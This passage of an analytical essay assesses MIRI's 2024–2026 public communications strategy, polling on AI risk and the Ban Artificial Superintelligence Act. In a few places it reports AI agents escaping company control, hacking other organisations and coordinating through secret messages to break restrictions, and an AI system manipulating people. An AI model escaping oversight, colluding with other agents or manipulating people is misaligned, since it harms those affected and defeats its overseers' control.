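The detailed reference became a supplement on the book's website. Duleba had planned it as a place for the nuance that a short popular book must leave out. The authors take up questions a doubtful reader might ask, as on the page about avoiding talk of extinction, so readers can go straight to their own objection. MIRI also published an annotated treaty draft on the site when the book came out.

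Because the additional material is online, someone who reads only the book may think its authors have no further evidence. Barnett and his co-authors complained that the main chapter on misalignment relied on invented stories, although they knew the appendix described real cases. A general reader is much less likely than a professional critic to check the appendix, so the strongest evidence needs to appear in the book as well.

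### Protests and calls to action

Duleba also listed three kinds of work her team would not invest in, so that its small staff could concentrate on writing. The first was protests, demonstrations and grassroots advocacy, which she thought other groups were better placed to do.

MIRI has since moved closer to this work but has not taken over organising it. In its March 2026 newsletter, MIRI reported on a march that the group Stop the AI Race held in San Francisco on 21 March. The marchers asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause frontier research if every other major lab did the same. A few days later, a protester repeated the demand to Anthropic in an opinion article for Fortune (2026) and also called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating the chips it needs.

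The conditional promise is weaker than what MIRI wants, since it covers companies but not governments and takes effect only if every major lab joins. MIRI can still support the march because it draws attention to the race. In June MIRI went further and advertised the group's next march, giving the date, time, address and registration link.

The June newsletter also asked readers to contact their political representatives and urge them to support an international halt. MIRI thought the timing was right because Anthropic had just written that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The request was grassroots advocacy, even though it named no particular bill. MIRI no longer avoids such advocacy altogether, though it still leaves the organising to others.

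### Demonstrations of dangerous abilities

MIRI also chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. Other groups were already doing this, and Duleba did not think her team would be especially good at it. She also thought the abilities that worry MIRI most could not be demonstrated until it was too late, since nobody can safely show an audience an AI that is able to take over the world. She still welcomed other people's demonstrations of earlier warning signs.

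In 2026 the public saw such warning signs without anyone staging them. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that by March Anthropic had found that its model Mythos had hacking ability comparable to a nation state's. In April the company announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. Over the summer OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked other companies, and an Anthropic system manipulated people in a similar incident.

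These incidents gave MIRI better examples than its small communications team could have built. A sceptic can dismiss a staged demonstration as a trick more easily than an incident that embarrassed the company responsible. Duleba's reason of principle still holds for the final danger, because people survived these incidents and could study them, which means the agents did not have the abilities MIRI fears most.

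### Yudkowsky's public profile

Duleba also decided against raising Yudkowsky's personal fame, because MIRI already relied on him too heavily. She expected his profile to grow anyway as the public paid more attention to AI.

The book made this aim hard to keep, because MIRI was now spending money to promote a work with Yudkowsky's name on the cover. Four days before publication, the New York Times ran a profile of him. In a passage reproduced by Currier (2025) on an ethics blog, the reporter recalled Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that AI had a 99.5 per cent chance of killing him, and described Yudkowsky as Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher. The same day as the profile, Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, quoted Yudkowsky's answer to the worry that he would put people off: "Someone, at some point, just has to say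 what's actually happening".

The book made Soares a second public figure alongside Yudkowsky, since broadcasters could interview him about it as co-author without needing Yudkowsky. In spring 2026 Soares appeared in a debate hosted by the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson, spoke at a CNBC summit for chief executives and gave long interviews to the British outlets Novara Media and Americano. A clip from his talk at Harvard spread widely on TikTok. Bourgon discussed Mythos on Fox News. MIRI listed no appearance by Yudkowsky among that quarter's highlights.

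MIRI reduced its dependence on Yudkowsky, though he remained prominent. A book by Soares alone would have done more to diversify who represented MIRI in public, but it would probably have attracted less attention at first.

### Helping other people raise the alarm

In December 2025, with the book and supplement finished, MIRI expected to produce less new content in 2026 and to use its existing library to support people who were warning their own audiences. Its staff had noticed that people seemed more receptive when they heard about the problem through channels they already trusted. MIRI also planned to respond more to the news.

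This works much like Duleba's original plan to reach officials through their advisers. A viewer who has followed a science channel for years may listen to its presenter on AI but ignore the same argument from an unfamiliar institute. However, MIRI gives up control over the wording, since an independent film-maker does not have to follow the strict rules about weak arguments and overstatement that MIRI's own writers follow.

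The documentary *The AI Doc* was an early example. Two MIRI staff members gave interviews for it, but MIRI had no other part in the production. In March 2026 MIRI asked supporters to help make the cinema release a success. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, which the film-makers told MIRI was more than the average documentary earns in its entire run. MIRI still thought the film had not reached a critical mass. When it became available for streaming, MIRI asked readers to review it, make short videos about it and recommend it to friends.

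MIRI's writers also prepared answers to common questions for newcomers to the subject who had seen the film. The answers include points the writers wished the film had covered in more detail. A film-goer who searches for more information can then find MIRI's explanation, just as a podcast listener can find the book, but in this case someone else had already done the expensive work of attracting the audience.

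In June MIRI also recommended *Seat at the Table*, a 16-minute fictional film about superintelligence from Foregone Films. Another group, Rational Animations, made a video using ideas from the book's tenth chapter, on why alignment is so difficult. MIRI made graphics for supporters to share, and its governance researchers wrote plain summaries of two technical papers.

MIRI kept writing, however. In the same quarter it published a memo by Joe Rogero on what an OpenAI model's solution to a famous mathematical problem implied about AI's abilities, and an opinion article in The Hill, a newspaper read in Congress. It had less need for another large reference work, and put more effort into short pieces and other people's projects.

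### AI StopWatch

The biggest new project of 2026 was a news channel, AI StopWatch, which MIRI announced on 30 June after already publishing coverage in May and June. MIRI's writers and analysts comment on AI news every day. Readers can follow short notes as they appear or read a daily digest, and there is also a podcast version. MIRI called the channel an experiment and hoped that keeping people informed would make it easier for them to start good conversations about AI.

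Besides extinction, StopWatch covers jobs, robots, privacy and "slop", the flood of low-quality AI-generated material. MIRI expected this range to surprise its long-time readers. It hoped that people who don't worry about extinction would come for honest commentary on other subjects and later be more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger.

This is close to what a hostile commenter had recommended in 2024. A separate channel reduces the risk of blurring the message, because MIRI can keep the book and website focused on superintelligence and discuss everything else on StopWatch. StopWatch also lets readers check MIRI's judgement, because someone who cannot assess a forecast of extinction can see whether the same writers are accurate and fair about jobs or privacy.

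Publishing daily makes MIRI's writing rules harder to follow and gives its writers more chances to make a careless claim. In 2024 the team spent months on the text of a website, but a news writer may have only a few hours to check an argument. Howe had already said that MIRI would accept some awkwardness in exchange for speed, but a careless claim could still damage the trust that StopWatch is supposed to build.

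### The attention of autumn 2026

StopWatch was a few months old when public interest in AI risk rose sharply. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X spread quickly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81* that attention grew further when the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of these companies had also asked for the "tools" to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026).

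A week after Coxon resigned, on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and colleagues announced that they were giving away 1,000 electronic copies, which readers could claim for themselves, a loved one or a friend.

That autumn, in an update called "Meeting the moment", MIRI named Coxon's resignation first among the events behind the new global conversation on AI. In Duleba's original example, a newcomer first heard about the danger from MIRI on a talk show or social media, but by September 2026 they could hear about it from the people building the technology.

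## Judging whether the strategy worked

When Akash asked in 2024 how MIRI would judge its communications work, Duleba answered that the only concrete measure that really mattered was "do we survive". Nobody can use that measure to correct a campaign while it is running, so in the same discussion she described what she hoped to see by the end of 2024 and what would count as failure.

### Duleba's tests

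Duleba wanted new writers she could trust and reports that MIRI's material had helped in policy conversations. She also wanted the team to produce good material much faster, join conversations about current events, and handle many more press requests, most of which it was turning down. She hoped the new website would have a strong and growing readership.

In a failed year, MIRI would still depend on specific people and have more good press requests than it could handle. It would have produced nothing, the book would be stuck, and the new website would be worse than the old one or have no visitors. Duleba gave no deadlines or numerical targets because she thought people are less likely to finish big projects if they publicly announce what they will do by when.

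The scores below are therefore judgements. They are based mostly on MIRI's own accounts, namely Howe's review of 2024 and the December 2025 fundraising appeal.

| Test | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New staff write for MIRI | Partly. Howe wrote for MIRI's blog, and the writers helped the governance team finish papers | Probably, although Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the main work |
| Faster output | No. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published | Yes. The book, its online supplement and a draft treaty all came out |
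| Capacity for press requests | Unclear. Demand fell, but MIRI still lacked spokespeople | Yes, judging by the number of major interviews |
| Website readership | Untested. The new site missed its 2024 launch dates | Unknown. MIRI gave no traffic figures |
| Help in policy conversations | Unclear. Howe mentioned no such reports | Yes, according to MIRI |
| Less dependence on a few people | No. Yudkowsky made all three of the year's main appearances | No. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers held most policy meetings |

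The fall in press demand makes one of these tests easier to pass. A team that answers 10 of 50 requests one year and 10 of 25 the next raises its success rate from 20 to 40 per cent without doing any more work. Howe did not say how many requests MIRI received or declined.

MIRI's claim to have passed the policy test in 2025 rests on two kinds of feedback. People in government and at think tanks told MIRI the governance team's papers were useful, and some ranked them among the best of their kind. Several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI did not name any of these people, so outsiders cannot ask them what they changed their minds about.

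A reader of the fundraising appeal asked which past projects had been "home runs", and how MIRI could tell that they had achieved their goals. An employee, speaking personally, replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk". The employee said that MIRI makes many unusual bets, each with a small chance of working, and does not want to justify every one exhaustively. They also thought MIRI was good at estimating the odds of its own projects. If MIRI published its estimates in advance, outsiders could check whether, for example, about three in ten of the projects it rated at 30 per cent succeeded.

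In its December 2025 newsletter, MIRI (2025) wrote that "The mission is going well" and cited the discussion of the book, the draft agreement and the growing time its staff spent with policymakers in Washington. MIRI was more careful in its longer appeal, where it wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. This second assessment is more accurate, because two of the three items in the newsletter describe MIRI's own work rather than its effect on anyone.

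### Attention and public opinion

MIRI saw promising signs in late 2025. Mainstream reporters covering the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence, and strangers and friends seemed to take the subject more seriously when MIRI's staff raised it. But people who talk to MIRI's staff are not a random sample of the public, so polls are a better guide.

In a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In October, the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI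 is developing too fast*, 2026).

Neither question was about a halt. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent can truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned" about it, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want companies to slow down a little, not stop.

Many Americans were already worried about AI before MIRI changed its strategy. In May 2023, 61 per cent told Reuters and Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity. The gap between this figure and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent doesn't show that concern grew, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

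For several years the Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, and repeating the question makes its results easier to compare. The share who felt more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in December 2022, 52 per cent in August 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025. Almost all of the rise came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when Hinton and Bengio spoke out and Yudkowsky published his TIME article. MIRI adopted its new strategy afterwards, and concern then stayed level through the June 2025 poll, three months before the book came out. Pew's question is about daily life, so a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

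A rough calculation suggests that MIRI could not have moved national opinion much by speaking to people directly. The United States has about 265 million adults. If 8 million of them, or 3 per cent, watched an interview with Yudkowsky or Soares, and one viewer in ten became worried for the first time, the share of adults who are worried would rise by 0.3 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would not detect the change.

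MIRI could still have had a larger effect through people with bigger audiences. In spring 2026, for example, Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted a debate with Soares and five other panellists, and ended it by endorsing a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI counted this as a highlight of the quarter. If a few more presenters did the same, their viewers might hear MIRI's argument without hearing of MIRI, and polls about MIRI would not measure that effect.

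Soares's talk at Harvard produced the closest thing to a direct measurement. Organisers surveyed the audience's views on existential risk from AI before and after the event, and MIRI wrote that the results showed the talk had "made waves". Such a survey can detect an immediate change in the people who came, but they had chosen to attend, knew what the speaker wanted them to think, and might have returned to their old views within a month.

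### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Critics of campaigns like MIRI's have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, MIRI could draw attention away from other causes and alienate people who might otherwise support regulation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about various dangers.

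Headlines about catastrophe raised people's concern about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms whichever headlines they had read. This is somewhat encouraging for MIRI, because it suggests that a message about extinction can raise concern without drawing attention away from other campaigns. However, the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and the two issues could still compete for legislators' limited hearing time.

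The results also fit the British trial from March 2026, in which extinction did less than any other harm to motivate people to act. People can accept that extinction is possible and still care more about a danger they have encountered.

### Access to policymakers

MIRI had access to senior politicians before it made communication its main work. Bourgon introduced MIRI as a research nonprofit in his *Written statement* (29 November 2023) to Chuck Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios. Later invitations are therefore evidence of progress only if they are more frequent or officials do more after the meeting.

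Invitations did become more varied. In late November 2025, Bourgon testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee. Aaron Scher spoke to the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisory board on an expert panel about verifying AI agreements. In 2024 and 2025, the governance team also joined the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI, where it tried to make the rules more relevant to misaligned systems. MIRI thought its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier, but said it "remains to be seen" how much they would lead to action.

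Some politicians have begun to discuss the subject more openly. In mid-2025, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would praise it publicly. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy at a congressional hearing, and he later posted about legislation on whether people can control AI. MIRI reported both events in its March 2026 newsletter, along with a briefing on superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Senator Bernie Sanders.

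Holding up a book is a small act, but anyone can check that it happened and when. Unlike anonymous praise, it also connects a named legislator to MIRI's work.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It came closer to MIRI's demand than any other bill American legislators had proposed by then.

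Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The first definition sets a lower bar than MIRI's usual meaning, since a system could qualify by only matching human performance.

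The bill would also ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

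Like MIRI's draft agreement, the bill would restrict systems that fall short of superintelligence. But its pause on advanced AI is weaker than the one MIRI wants, in which the major powers stop together for as long as alignment takes. The bill's pause would bind only the United States, though the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, and it could end as soon as the department had rules in place. Sanders and Casar go further than MIRI in wanting to ban superintelligence permanently, since MIRI would regard a future without it as a tragedy.

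Critics think the bill covers too much. Del Schlangen argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that it would outlaw systems for what they could do, before they had done any harm. The first of its six precursors is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". He concluded that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would ban systems that the leading companies are developing now. He also objected that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

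A supporter of MIRI would probably see the first point as a strength, because MIRI wants companies to stop developing such systems. But it also shows legislators what they would be voting for, and a member of Congress who wants to prevent a future superintelligence may not be ready to ban a product that constituents use at work.

The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In November Casar was already discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican support. Duleba had feared that ordinary politics would weaken strong proposals, and Casar, a sponsor of this one, suggested a narrower version within two months. A ban on recursive self-improvement could still matter a great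 deal if that is how companies would reach superintelligence.

The wider politics were also difficult. That September, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that his group preferred "a more measured approach".

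The sponsors' politics could make a ban look like a progressive cause. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that Sanders wanted candidates to start talking about the subject at once. This would put it before voters, as MIRI's theory requires, but might also lead them to judge it by party. There is some sign that concern about AI can cross party lines, since Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that Sanders and Steve Bannon had found common cause against data centres.

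### The goal itself

MIRI has not achieved its goal. Companies are still developing frontier AI, and the major powers have not agreed to halt it. Progress may have sped up. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

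The lack of a halt after two and a half years is weak evidence about whether MIRI chose well. Duleba called MIRI's proposals an incredible longshot from the beginning, and a longshot usually fails even when it is the best option available. Suppose a good strategy had a 5 per cent chance of producing a halt by now and a bad one had a 1 per cent chance. Seeing no halt would then be 95 per cent likely with a good strategy and 99 per cent likely with a bad one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower the chance that the strategy was good from 50 per cent to about 49.

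Changes in what voters and officials think are therefore more useful evidence than whether the final goal has been met. But such a change is evidence that MIRI's strategy worked only if MIRI helped to cause it.

### The attribution problem

To measure MIRI's effect, we would need to compare what happened with what would have happened without its campaign. Nobody can observe the second case, and several other events at the same time could explain most of the change.

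AI systems improved quickly, which made predictions about superintelligence easier to believe. In 2026 AI agents escaped from several companies' control and broke into other organisations' computers. Many people feared for their jobs. Hinton and Bengio had been warning of extinction since 2023.

Other campaigners were asking for similar things. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a PauseAI gathering, describes participants who trained in lobbying and then asked politicians for public statements on extinction risk and a US-China treaty to halt frontier AI. If a politician met them and then endorsed such a treaty, the endorsement could look like a success for MIRI.

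Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how much a warning's reach can depend on who gives it. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's warning had spread so widely when many similar ones had not. It resembled what MIRI had been saying for years, but Coxon had worked at one of the companies he accused.

*AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a news round-up from the same month, offers an explanation in which MIRI could have had a larger role. In a preference cascade, people who have kept an opinion to themselves speak up after hearing others express it, which encourages still more people to do so. By this account, people were already admitting that they thought AI might kill everyone, and Coxon turned the cascade into an "avalanche". MIRI may have helped to start the cascade by making the opinion easier to express. But if many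 people already held the view privately, MIRI might have led them to voice it without persuading anyone.

Causes can also work together, and then there is more than one way to divide the credit. Suppose a senator has a 5 per cent chance of proposing a ban if there are no briefings and no accidents. Briefings alone raise the chance to 10 per cent, accidents alone to 20 per cent, and both to 50 per cent. The briefings add 5 percentage points if there are no accidents and 30 if there are.

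One solution is the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over the different orders in which the causes could occur. The briefings get (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points and the accidents get (15 + 40) / 2 = 27.5, which add up to the total increase of 45. This divides the credit consistently, but we would have to know all four probabilities first, and we can observe only one combination of causes.

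In January 2024, Bourgon argued that making the case in advance might prove useful after an AI disaster. If he was right, a campaign could look like a failure for years and then matter a great deal once something went wrong. MIRI could also easily claim credit for any reaction to an accident, whether or not its arguments had contributed.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

Dated statements by lawmakers would be the most helpful evidence for judging individual cases. A briefing probably mattered if a senator first mentions extinction a week later and repeats an unusual argument from it, but probably didn't if the senator had made the same argument a year earlier. A lawmaker's own account is useful too, although politicians may not remember where they first heard an idea and have little reason to credit an unpopular group.

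Survey experiments can compare the messages. A researcher could randomly assign several thousand people to read a passage from MIRI's book, a report of an AI agent escaping, Coxon's resignation post, a forecast of job losses, or an unrelated article. Everyone would answer the same question about a halt immediately afterward and again a month later. If only the escape report had a lasting effect, this would suggest events had changed opinion more than argument had. A sixth group could read both the book passage and the escape report, to show whether MIRI's explanation makes accidents more persuasive.

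Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about catastrophe can raise concern, which answers part of this question. The experiments did not measure how many people saw such headlines because of MIRI.

The best evidence of an effect on policymakers would come from comparing briefed offices with similar offices that were not briefed. ControlAI has published counts of its briefings in Britain, but without such a comparison. Suppose MIRI briefs 50 of 100 similar offices, and at the start 4 per cent of each group have publicly mentioned extinction from AI. A year later the share is 20 per cent among the briefed offices and 10 per cent among the others. The 6-point rise among the others presumably reflects news that everyone saw. Subtracting it from the briefed group's 16-point rise gives an estimated effect of 10 points.

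The comparison would mislead us if the briefed offices had agreed to meet because they were already interested. MIRI could avoid this by finding 100 willing offices and randomly choosing 50 to brief first. Even then, the sample would be small, and with these numbers the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 24 points. Staff in different offices also talk to each other, which would make the two groups more alike and the effect harder to detect.

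To collect this evidence, MIRI would have to delay some briefings on a subject it considers urgent, and officials who speak to it in confidence might object to being part of a study. But it could publish how many offices it briefs and how many of them later act, without naming any.

### Sanders as a worked example

Sanders is the best case to examine because MIRI briefed him and he later proposed a ban. The order of events is partly clear.

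| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | Sanders suggests a possible moratorium on new data centres |
| By March 2026 | Yudkowsky and Soares brief Sanders |
| 25 March 2026 | He introduces a bill for the moratorium |
| 30 April 2026 | He hosts a forum on the existential threat of AI |
| 18 June 2026 | He introduces a bill for public ownership of AI companies |
| July 2026 | The escape of OpenAI's agents becomes public |
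| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce the superintelligence ban |
| 9 September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar unveil the bill |

Sanders had his own reasons, apart from MIRI's arguments, to distrust AI companies and want to slow them down. *Bernie Sanders criticizes AI as ‘the most consequential technology in humanity’ (2025)* describes a television interview in which he connected the ambitions of "the richest people in the world" with economic insecurity for ordinary Americans.

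Sanders's March bill would have stopped data centre construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public. *Section by Section (2026)*, a summary of the bill, begins its list of warnings with Elon Musk, who compared AI to "summoning the demon", and Dario Amodei, who predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. When Sanders announced the bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, she gave surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills as reasons for it. *AI populism's safety problem*, an article in Transformer, described the bill as part of a wave of AI populism that was not working out quite as traditional AI safety advocates might have hoped.

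The forum in April was much closer to MIRI's concerns. Sanders called it "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation" and compared the treaty he wanted with Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons. He told viewers there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate, although Schumer's forum had taken up the subject in 2023. MIRI's briefing could explain why Sanders moved from discussing data centres to warning about extinction and seeking a treaty. But he cited many experts' warnings at the forum, and any of those could have had the same effect.

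He kept his earlier concerns. In June he introduced a bill to give the public a 50 per cent share of the largest AI companies, and warned about jobs, privacy and mental health. If MIRI influenced him, it added extinction to his reasons for regulating AI without replacing the others, as Hoes and Gilardi's results would lead us to expect.

The escape of OpenAI's agents is the best-documented reason for the September bill. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, the sponsors described over 1,000 agents that had reached the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions. They quoted the agents' secret messages and complained that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Coxon resigned six days after the announcement, so his resignation cannot explain the decision to propose a ban, though it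 may have helped the bill get a more serious hearing.

Sanders and Casar also presented their bill as a way to hold the companies to their promises. Anthropic had written in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay releases if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI had made similar commitments. Karnofsky had promoted conditional promises of this kind. In this case, the inside game gave the two legislators an argument for a ban, and its contribution is easier to document than MIRI's.

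Neither the press release nor the one-page summary mentions MIRI or its book. This is only weak evidence against MIRI's influence, because politicians often don't name their advisers, and an angry message from an escaped AI agent is more persuasive in a press release than a credit to a nonprofit. The known facts support the claim that MIRI spoke to Sanders before he held the forum and proposed the ban, but not that MIRI changed his mind or helped write the bill.

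Sanders's staff could answer much of this. Notes from the briefing would show whether he already feared extinction when Yudkowsky and Soares arrived. Early drafts of the bill, with dates and the names of outside advisers, would show who suggested the ban on precursors and whether work on it began before the agents escaped. Comparing Sanders with other members of Congress whom MIRI briefed, especially those who have since done nothing, would also help.
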